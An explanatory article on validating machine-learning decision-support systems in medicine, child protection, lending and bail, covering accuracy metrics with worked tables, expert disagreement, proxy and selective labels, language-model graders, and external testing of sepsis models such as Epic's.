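# Validating and deploying machine-learning decision support in high-stakes settings

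## What decision-support systems do and how their accuracy is described

A decision-support system is software that informs a decision that a person makes. A hospital's software may estimate how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while a doctor decides whether to start antibiotics. A child-protection agency's software may score a report of neglect while a social worker decides whether to investigate. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional medical form, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of clinical knowledge and gives the clinician an assessment or a recommendation. In machine-learning decision support, some or all of that store is replaced by a model, which is a formula that an algorithm has fitted to many past cases.

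Decision-support systems produce several kinds of output. A risk score is a number given to a person or case, such as someone's chance of a future heart attack based on their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test. An image reader marks or labels what a picture may contain, such as a suspected nodule on a CT scan. A language-model adviser takes a case described in ordinary words and writes a list of diagnoses, a plan or a briefing. Fusion platforms gather many sources of data into one display and may rank the user's options. Two examples are MetaConstellation, made by the software company Palantir, and the US military's Maven Smart System. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social-media posts, using different models to extract objects from the images and names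 or places from the text. Much of what outsiders know about MetaConstellation comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without examining it.

Computer-based decision-support systems go back to the 1970s. Mycin, which advised on bacterial infections in hospital patients, and Internist-1, which covered internal medicine, stored experts' knowledge explicitly, often as if-then rules. *Clinical decision support system RHINA* notes that the quality of such systems depended far more on that knowledge than on the mechanism that applied it. The early medical systems were slow to use, connected badly with other hospital software and often stayed in universities. Military systems of the period relied on intricate decision trees, which developers extended by hand. Machine learning then shifted the labour from writing rules to collecting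 data. Language models are the newest addition, and they complicate testing because a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so testers have to pick one.

### Where support ends and automation begins

By definition, an automated decision-making system decides without human intervention, while a decision support system leaves the decision to a person. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) treats the difference as one of degree. Software that carries out its own recommendations helps most when the workload is heavy and the software is reliable. Software that only recommends may save less work, but people have a better chance of noticing when it fails.

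Whether a system supports a decision or makes it depends in practice on what the person does with the output. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). EU data-protection law prohibits, with some exceptions, decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, computing the score is itself an automated decision. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the agency would have made no decision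 and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

US rules for federal agencies use a similar test. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies to apply minimum risk-management practices to "high-impact AI". The term covers AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with legal or other significant effect, according to the definition quoted in the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. In its guidance on the *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) interprets this to mean that an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting it. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not take a use out of the high-impact category.

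*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules on which software counts as a regulated medical device. Software can avoid device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and need not rely primarily on it. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements can therefore fall outside the agency's enforcement, while the same program falls within it if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The rule determines only which software the FDA regulates, so both versions are still decision support in the ordinary sense.

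None of these authorities accepts the mere presence of a human as enough. They consider how much weight the output carries in the decision, which one can try to measure, though it is difficult. Bank staff who follow a score 98% of the time may be accepting it without review, or they may have reviewed every file and agreed with a good score. Cases where the score is wrong distinguish the two, and automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence, matters most in those cases. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that many of the discrimination risks are similar whether the algorithm decides alone or assists a person.

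### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when errors do severe harm that is hard to reverse and falls on people who did not choose the system. Child protection meets all three conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) points out that decisions there can deprive children of growing up in their biological families, and parents of the chance to correct their own behaviour. They can also protect a child from a dangerous home, so errors in either direction are harmful. A bad model can make many errors of both kinds. The same paper mentions a proprietary model that classed too many children as at high risk of severe harm while missing children who went on to suffer it.

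An irreversible action needs more evidence than a reversible one. *Metis AI* (2026) takes this argument from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Whoever commits gives up the chance to wait and learn more, and that chance has value. The expected benefit of committing must therefore be large enough to outweigh the value of waiting. This means the same score can justify a phone call to a family without justifying the removal of a child.

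*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) argues that people who cannot opt out of a system may be harmed by it more often. It gives the example of an automated welfare-services agent that has learned only the prestige variety of a language, when the people who most need the services speak a colloquial one. The borrower in the SCHUFA case was in a comparable position, because she had applied to a lender but the score came from a company she had not approached.

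### The chain from data to outcome

A model takes data about a case and returns an output, such as a score. A threshold turns the score into an alert or a recommendation. An expert then makes a decision, somebody acts on it, and the action has an outcome for the person affected. Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, draw a similar sequence as a loop, adapted from the military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In their version, data on the results of an action can be added to the training set and change the next model.

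The main argument for leaving the decision to a person is that the model works only from its input data. The expert may be able to look at the patient or visit the home, and may know things that no field in the database records. Preece and colleagues call these "unknown knowns", meaning things the human knows that are outside the machine's scope. The argument depends on the expert routinely using that knowledge when it conflicts with the score.

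Experts are supposed to learn from experience when to trust an AI's suggestions. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) describes this as a repeating cycle in which the AI suggests a possibly mistaken action, and the person decides what to do and then learns from feedback from the environment. In many high-stakes settings, that feedback arrives late or never. For example, a social worker who closes a case may not hear of the family again.

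### Describing accuracy: one worked table

Most published figures about a system describe the early part of the chain: the model's output and the alerts that a threshold produces from it. Computing them requires a reference standard, meaning whatever counts as the right answer for each case. Suppose a hospital tests an alert on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the condition according to the reference standard.

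| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition is present, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 873 of 970, or 90%. For a doctor looking at an alert, the figure that matters is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Here it is 18 of 115, or about 16%, so roughly five alerts in six are false.

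Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The system gets 891 cases right, or 89%. A program that never raised an alert would find nobody, yet it would get 970 cases right, or 97%.

An alert with a PPV of 16% is still informative, because it raises the patient's chance of having the condition about fivefold from 3%. If there is no alert, the chance falls to 12 in 885, or 1.4%. Whether an increase from 3% to 16% is worth an interruption depends on what the doctor can do about the condition and what harm or expense that would involve.

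The PPV depends heavily on the base rate. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and b for the base rate. Then

PPV = s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)).

With the figures above, the positive predictive value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.097), or about 0.16. In the next table, sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%, and only how common the condition is among 1,000 patients changes.

| Base rate | True cases | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
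|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| 3% | 30 | 18 | 97 | 16% |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 70 | 72% |

Nothing in the software differs between the rows. A developer who tests on a collection in which half the cases are true, as may happen when true cases are scarce and researchers gather them on purpose, would find a PPV of 86%. A hospital with a base rate of 3% would buy that system and get 16%. To bring the PPV up to even 50% at that base rate, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98%. (All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity carry over from one population to another. Often they do not, since the mild cases on a general ward may be harder to detect than the severe ones in intensive care.)

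Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all change when the threshold moves. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The 1,000 patients form 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs of a true case and a non-case, and the AUROC is the share in which the true case scores higher, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ranking.

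The AUROC compares true cases with non-cases pair by pair, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. It would be the same for every row of the second table, although the PPV ranges from 6% to 72%. It is therefore convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to what a ward will experience. It also does not show whether 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% turn out to be cases, because halving every score would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

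### Accurate output and useful decisions

Suppose, for illustration, that doctors had already recognised the condition in 12 of the 18 patients with true alerts, so only six alerts provide new information. Suppose also that doctors dismiss half of these six because they have learned that most alerts are false. Care then changes for three patients, and if earlier treatment helps one in three, one patient benefits. If doctors also start unnecessary treatment for ten of the 97 patients with false alerts, and it seriously harms two, the system has done more harm than good, although its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged.

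A more sensitive model may not help more patients. Raising the sensitivity to 90% would produce 27 true alerts, but if the doctors had already recognised the nine additional patients, the benefit would still be one patient. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* describes the hoped-for sequence in medicine, in which better decisions improve practitioners' performance and this in turn benefits patients. Each step needs its own evidence. Preece and colleagues likewise distinguish a model's impact on an organisation from its performance as shown in a table of true and false positives and negatives. They add that many people share in a decision in large organisations, which makes the effect of adding software hard to trace.

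Software engineers have an older pair of terms for much the same gap. Verification checks that a system complies with its specification, or "building the system right". Validation checks that it meets the needs of those who will use it, "building the right system". Suppose that a specification calls for a program that predicts which patients will receive a diagnosis of sepsis within 24 hours. Engineers can verify that the program reads the correct laboratory values and computes the score as designed. If it mostly flags patients whose doctors have already ordered the tests for sepsis, it passes verification and is still unfit for giving early warning. (Machine-learning researchers also use "validation" for the narrower business of checking a model on data held back from training. A model can pass that check and fail the broader one.)

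Preece and colleagues blame the "AI winter" that began in the late 1980s on this kind of failure, in which the technology often performed well by technical measures but still disappointed its users. They do not conclude that users must understand how every model works. Doctors prescribe some drugs on solid evidence that they work, even though nobody fully knows how, and similar evidence could justify relying on an opaque model. But an intervention that worked in one place can still fail in another, for reasons that the model does not account for and its users did not foresee.

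## Comparing a system with expert judgement

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the reference standard, which is usually what later happened to the person, the result of a definitive test, or the verdict of a panel of experts.

The decision under study can change a later outcome, such as death within a day or a missed court date, even though this kind of outcome looks the most objective. If an alert prompts a doctor to treat a patient who then recovers, the records may show a false alarm. The outcome may also be missing for many cases because someone acted to prevent it.

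A definitive test, such as a biopsy for suspected cancer, gives an answer sooner. But doctors do not biopsy people who seem healthy, so the cases with a result are mostly ones that somebody already suspected. The study either excludes patients whose disease everyone missed or counts them as healthy. A person may also have to interpret the test result. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosing proliferative breast lesions reached only "fair" agreement.

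If neither an outcome nor a test is available, testers ask experts to label each case, then take the majority view or have a senior colleague settle disputes. A panel can answer almost any question, including ones a biopsy can't, such as what a doctor should do next. Its labels are unreliable when members disagree. They are also wrong when members share a mistake, which is harder to notice because the members agree.

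### Expert disagreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two radiologists, A and B, read the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia.

| | B: pneumonia | B: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pneumonia | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no pneumonia | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but some of that is luck. If each had handed out 30 diagnoses at random, both would have said pneumonia in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both would have said no pneumonia in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the observed agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most by which it could:

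κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa counts near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

Researchers describe the same kappa value in different ways. On the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use for Cohen's kappa, 0.52 is "weak". *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* calls the same value "moderate". Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost all the ratings are identical. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether a model's answers would have influenced their own decisions. Their ratings matched in 91.7% of cases, but kappa was −0.028,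 slightly worse than chance, because raters who nearly always give the same answer would also nearly always agree by chance. Raw agreement and kappa are best considered together.

Low agreement is common in medicine, even among specialists. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, doctors read heart tracings for signs of a blocked coronary artery. Five emergency specialists reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.399, and five residents reached 0.086. In the cardiovascular study, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes, and their individual agreement with the adjudicated answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.93.

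Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how such disagreement affects models trained on experts' judgements. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the severity of the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, using six variables such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from another dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, so a patient's severity score would have depended heavily on which consultant had labelled the training data. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tiny training sets rather than the doctors, since several models poorly reproduced their own consultant's ratings.

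The study also compared the models' predictions with whether patients left intensive care alive or died there. No consultant was a "super expert" whose labels everyone should have used. Training on the majority vote, the standard remedy for disagreement, consistently produced suboptimal models. In most cases, the best results came from dropping the consultants whose ratings a model could not learn and training on the consensus of the rest.

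### Why agreement with a panel cannot show superiority

If a panel labels 100 cases and gets ten wrong, a system that is right about all 100 will agree with the panel on 90 and score 90%. A system that copies the panel, mistakes included, will score 100%. The test ranks the copy above the perfect system, and nothing in the data reveals the error, because each of the ten disagreements looks like a mistake by the perfect system.

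A system can still come closer to the panel's verdict than a typical member does. In the cardiovascular study, five of eleven language models equalled or exceeded the clinicians' pooled agreement with the adjudicated answer. That is worth something, since a consensus removes some individual slips and a system that tracks it may be more consistent than one tired doctor. It does not remove errors that the whole profession makes. To show that a system is better than the panel, testers need a standard that the panel did not produce, such as a biopsy or a later outcome. (Military evaluators who rely on expert panels face the same limit, often with no later outcome to fall back on.)

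### Proxy labels: health-care cost for health need

Even an outcome that everyone can measure accurately may be the wrong one to use. It may be a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year.

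The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs. Databases don't record need directly, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict the next year's health-care costs. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and primary-care doctors considered whether to enrol the others above the 55th.

The algorithm worked equally well for Black and White patients when judged by cost, but not when judged by health. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers trace to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black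 patients. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underrate Black patients' need, even though race was not among its inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

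A further experiment compared models trained in the same way on the same data but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% selected by the model that predicted costs, and 26.7% of the top 3% selected by the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. Conventional accuracy figures would have shown little of how much the choice of label affected the racial makeup of the group selected.

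Doctors saw additional information about the patients referred to them and could have used it to correct the score, but they corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made this 18.3%, and choosing the sickest of them, as predicted by the researchers' own model, would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the result on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The new label is still a proxy. Records include a chronic condition only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may look healthier than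 they are. The researchers guarded against this in part by checking blood pressure and laboratory results, which were consistent with their finding. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones a programme can help most.

### Selective labels: the bail study

In some settings the right outcome can be observed for only part of the population. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Child protection has the same problem, because nobody can observe how a child removed from home would have fared there.

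Testing only on released defendants does not solve the problem. Suppose some defendants have threatened a witness. Judges hear about the threats in court and detain these defendants, but the threats are not in the database. Defendants with similar records who made no threats are released and behave well. A formula will learn that everyone with such a record is safe, and a test on released defendants will seem to confirm it.

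Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got round part of this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose, for illustration, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known, and use the formula to choose ten of them to detain. They then compare the crime rate of the remaining 80 with that of the 80 whom the strict judges released. If the formula's group commits fewer crimes, the formula chose its ten better than the strict judges chose their additional ten.

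The comparison is valid only if the two kinds of judge receive similar defendants, which is plausible where courts assign cases more or less at random. It also gives the formula some advantage, because the lenient judges had already jailed ten people, perhaps using information that the formula lacks. And it only tests decisions to detain more people, so it cannot show what would happen if a court followed the formula and released someone whom even the lenient judges would have jailed.

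The study's headline figures come from a broader policy simulation. Following the formula could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Jailing that many fewer people means releasing some defendants whom judges detained, so the simulation relies on estimates of how those defendants would have behaved. If judges had good reasons for detaining them that the records omit, the true gains would be smaller.

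Judges may also have concerns that a prediction of crime ignores. They may care more about violence than about minor offences, or want to reduce racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their simulation, including violent crime, and that the formula could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. That answers the most obvious objections, though a judge might also weigh a defendant's job or children. Economists have since built on the study to measure racial discrimination in pretrial algorithms, where missing outcomes cause the same difficulty. The bail results come from simulating the formula's choices, so they do not show what judges would do if they received its advice.

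### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison can favour one side even when the reference standard is sound. The system and the experts should work from the same information, taken at the same moment. If a sepsis model uses a blood test that a doctor ordered because they suspected sepsis, its input already reflects that doctor's judgement, which gives it an unfair advantage over a doctor who judged the case an hour earlier. Doctors are also at a disadvantage when researchers give them only a short typed summary and forbid them to examine the patient.

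The experts should be the people who would otherwise make the decision. In the study of heart tracings, the residents agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance, so a system that outperformed them would have passed an easy test. But if a hospital's residents read the tracings at night with nobody to ask, they are the right comparison for that shift.

Cases should arrive as they do in practice, for example as every eligible patient over several months, rather than as a selection of clear or interesting ones. However, such a sample may contain too few true cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. In the worked example of an alert tested on 1,000 patients, the sensitivity of 60% came from only 30 true cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 75%. Narrowing that to five percentage points either side would take about 370 true cases, or more than 12,000 patients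 at a base rate of 3%. Researchers therefore often add true cases, which saves effort but can make readers more alert to disease than they would be in ordinary practice.

A comparison also needs enough experts, so the usual design is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several experts all read the same set of cases. If ten radiologists each read 200 scans, the 2,000 readings are not independent, because a difficult scan misleads many readers and a weak reader errs on many scans. The analysis therefore treats both the readers and the scans as samples from larger populations, which widens the confidence interval. With only two radiologists, the result would still be weak evidence about radiologists in general, however many scans they read. Some studies have each reader go through the cases twice, with and without the system's output, several weeks apart so that memories fade. This measures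 how people respond to the system's advice rather than how well the system performs alone.

Developers often want to show that a system is about as good as experts, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster. Finding no significant difference does not establish this, because a small enough study will miss almost any difference. In a non-inferiority study, researchers instead fix a margin, the largest acceptable shortfall, and test whether the data rule out anything worse.

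Suppose the margin is five percentage points of sensitivity and the system comes out two points below the experts. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from six points worse to two points better, the system fails, because it could be six points worse. A larger study might find the same two-point shortfall with an interval from four points worse to no difference. The system would pass, even though it is probably a little worse than the experts.

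Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can choose one that the system meets. They should base it on the harm involved, since a margin of five percentage points in sensitivity allows 50 more missed cases per 1,000 true cases. Specificity needs its own margin because lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity but cause more false alarms. Careless work is a particular danger in these studies because random errors in the reference standard bring the scores of the system and the experts closer together, making a worse system look equivalent.

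### The dispute over clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before machine learning, and Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes the two methods by how they combine data. In the clinical method, a person thinks informally about the facts and may discuss them with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to reach the prediction. Both methods can use the same facts, including those collected by a human, such as an interviewer's ratings.

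*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the formula had no clear advantage, but only a small fraction of the 136 studies favoured the clinicians, according to the reading notes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Since a formula is usually cheaper than an expert and gives the same answer each time, equal accuracy is a good reason to use it.

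The standard objection to relying on a formula is that experts have information that the formula lacks. Meehl himself gave the best-known example, in which a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, people who are allowed to override a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none, and each mistaken override reduces accuracy. Whether overrides improve accuracy overall has to be measured in each setting.

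The evidence so far is not very encouraging for the experts. Under the assumptions of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the formula did better than bail judges, even though the judges could take account of what they saw and heard in court. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had extra information but corrected little of the score's bias. However, an average over many cases can hide a rare exception that matters a great deal, such as an allergy missing from the database. Reviews since Meehl's time have found that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. This suggests having experts record their observations as inputs to the formula, where possible, instead of adjusting its output by feel.

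### Grading the free text of language models

Meehl's formulas and the risk scores that followed produced a number or a category. A language-model adviser may write a page, and two good answers may share almost no sentences. Researchers therefore have physicians write a rubric, a list of things a good answer contains, with points for each. For example, an answer might earn two points for naming a blood clot in the lung among the likely causes. Physicians then grade the answers, ideally without knowing whether a doctor or a model wrote them.

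Physicians are slow and expensive graders, so researchers increasingly have another language model apply the rubric. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by collecting 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies and having models grade the same answers with the same rubrics. The table gives the share of answers on which two physicians agreed, and the share on which the best of three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5) agreed with physicians.

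| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency-department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The model that grades most like physicians changes from task to task, and identifying it requires physicians' scores for comparison. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on only 30% and Claude on 28%. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the case conferences an average of 71%, compared with 88% from physicians, but gave the emergency cases higher scores than physicians did. A study that used a single untested model as its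 grader could report quite different scores for the same answers.

As a remedy, Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on between two and 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the case conferences rose from 82% to 92%, matching the physicians' agreement with each other, and it reproduced the main findings of five published studies. But it learned to grade like one set of physicians, including any leniency they had. An expert panel may be wrong, and a grader trained to agree with it may repeat its errors.

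Other recent studies report high agreement where the criteria are narrow. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that the judge agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time on patients' questions about surgery, with a kappa of 0.852. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement over 3,864 rubric items, but all the answers came from one model, so the grader might do worse on another model's style. Agreement is lower when the criteria are vaguer. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which concerned eye problems, a model's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788 for accuracy but 0.436 for completeness. The ophthalmologist's kappa with a resident was only 0.572 for completeness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians had an average pairwise kappa of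 0.612 on whether answers were correct, and strong models came close to that level.

Model graders may also prefer text written by models. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all favoured replies to patients drafted by a GPT-4 system on all four criteria, unlike the clinicians who graded the replies. Those models are now old. Buckley and colleagues tested newer ones and found no systematic tendency to favour their own answers, but this does not rule out a shared preference for model-written text in general.

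A more basic problem is that a high rubric score may not require much clinical reasoning. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of recent case conferences that typically run to over 1,000 words. Its ten suggested diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases, and its first choice was correct in 12%. On four of five questions about how to manage a patient, it earned at least 80% of the available points within 50 tokens. The cases were too recent or too private for the model to have memorised them. PrecepTron, which graded the answers, may have scored some too highly, but the researchers doubt that this fully explains the results. They suggest that some questions reveal key details of the case and that the rubrics may reward good guesses. A developer can easily check for this by deleting most of each case, having the system answer again and grading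 the new answers. If the score barely falls, the test has measured little of what a doctor does with a full history.

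## Testing a system at new sites and on live data

A system that matches experts on one set of cases may do much worse at another hospital, or at the same hospital two years later. Developers and hospitals therefore test systems in stages, and each stage can reveal errors the previous one missed.

### From held-back records to silent running

In internal validation, developers test the model on records they held back from training. This reveals overfitting, in which a model has memorised peculiarities of its training cases that do not recur in new ones, but it cannot reveal a problem that affects all the records. For example, if a hospital measures a certain blood value only in patients doctors are already worried about, the held-back records will show the same pattern, and the model will appear to work.

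Records from a later period make a harder test. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models trained on emergency-department visits from 2016 to early 2020 and tested on visits from 2021 and 2022, with the start of the pandemic in between. It reports AUROCs above 0.92. A model that relied on something temporary, such as a treatment guideline hospitals later dropped, would probably have done worse. Still, when the later records come from the same hospital, much of the local equipment and record-keeping is unchanged.

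External validation in the stricter sense tests the finished model at other hospitals, and the results vary. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, cite a model for liver injury in sepsis whose AUROC fell from 0.838 in internal testing to 0.721 at another hospital system. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis from 22 measurements, kept its accuracy. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an external AUROC of 0.81, against 0.80 in internal validation, although the confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.86 is also consistent with a small drop.

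All these tests can use stored records, which are tidier than live data. A database may file a blood result under the time the nurse took the sample, although the result reached the ward an hour later. A model tested on that database scores better than it should because it uses results that nobody had yet. This fault shows up in silent running, in which the system works on live data but decision-makers do not see its output. Silent running also reveals broken data feeds and how many alerts staff would receive.

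Hiding the output protects the reference standard too. Under common definitions of sepsis, a patient counts as a case only if a doctor has ordered a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria) and antibiotics. If a visible alert prompts those orders, a false alarm can be counted as correct. A correct alert can also look false if the treatment it prompts succeeds. During silent running, however, doctors do not see warnings that might have helped, and nobody learns how they would have responded.

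### Leakage and shortcut learning

Leakage occurs when a predictor already contains the answer, or the expert's decision about it. For example, a sepsis model has leakage if its predictors include a blood test that a doctor ordered on suspicion of sepsis, or an order for antibiotics.

Every stage of testing may fail to reveal leakage. Doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a model that uses those orders to predict sepsis can stay accurate at a new hospital and during a silent run. To find leakage, researchers have to check when each input entered the record, then discard the predictions that the model made after doctors had begun to act.

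Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the condition in the training data but has no medical connection with it. In an early example, published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images, so a network could score well just by recognising where an image came from. Networks were very good at this, apparently in part because of the metal markers technicians place in the picture. The pneumonia model's AUROC was 0.93 on held-back images from the two sources and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

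External validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new site. Hospitals commonly use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move. A model that recognises portable images could therefore do fairly well at all these hospitals without detecting any disease.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

The most thoroughly tested case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's medical-records software. Epic built version 1 of the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to produce a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between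 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

An early outside test, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), found the model moderately accurate at five hospitals and better than the warning score they already used. The model did much worse when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, a PPV of 12%, and alerts on nearly one patient in five. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis (33% sensitivity).

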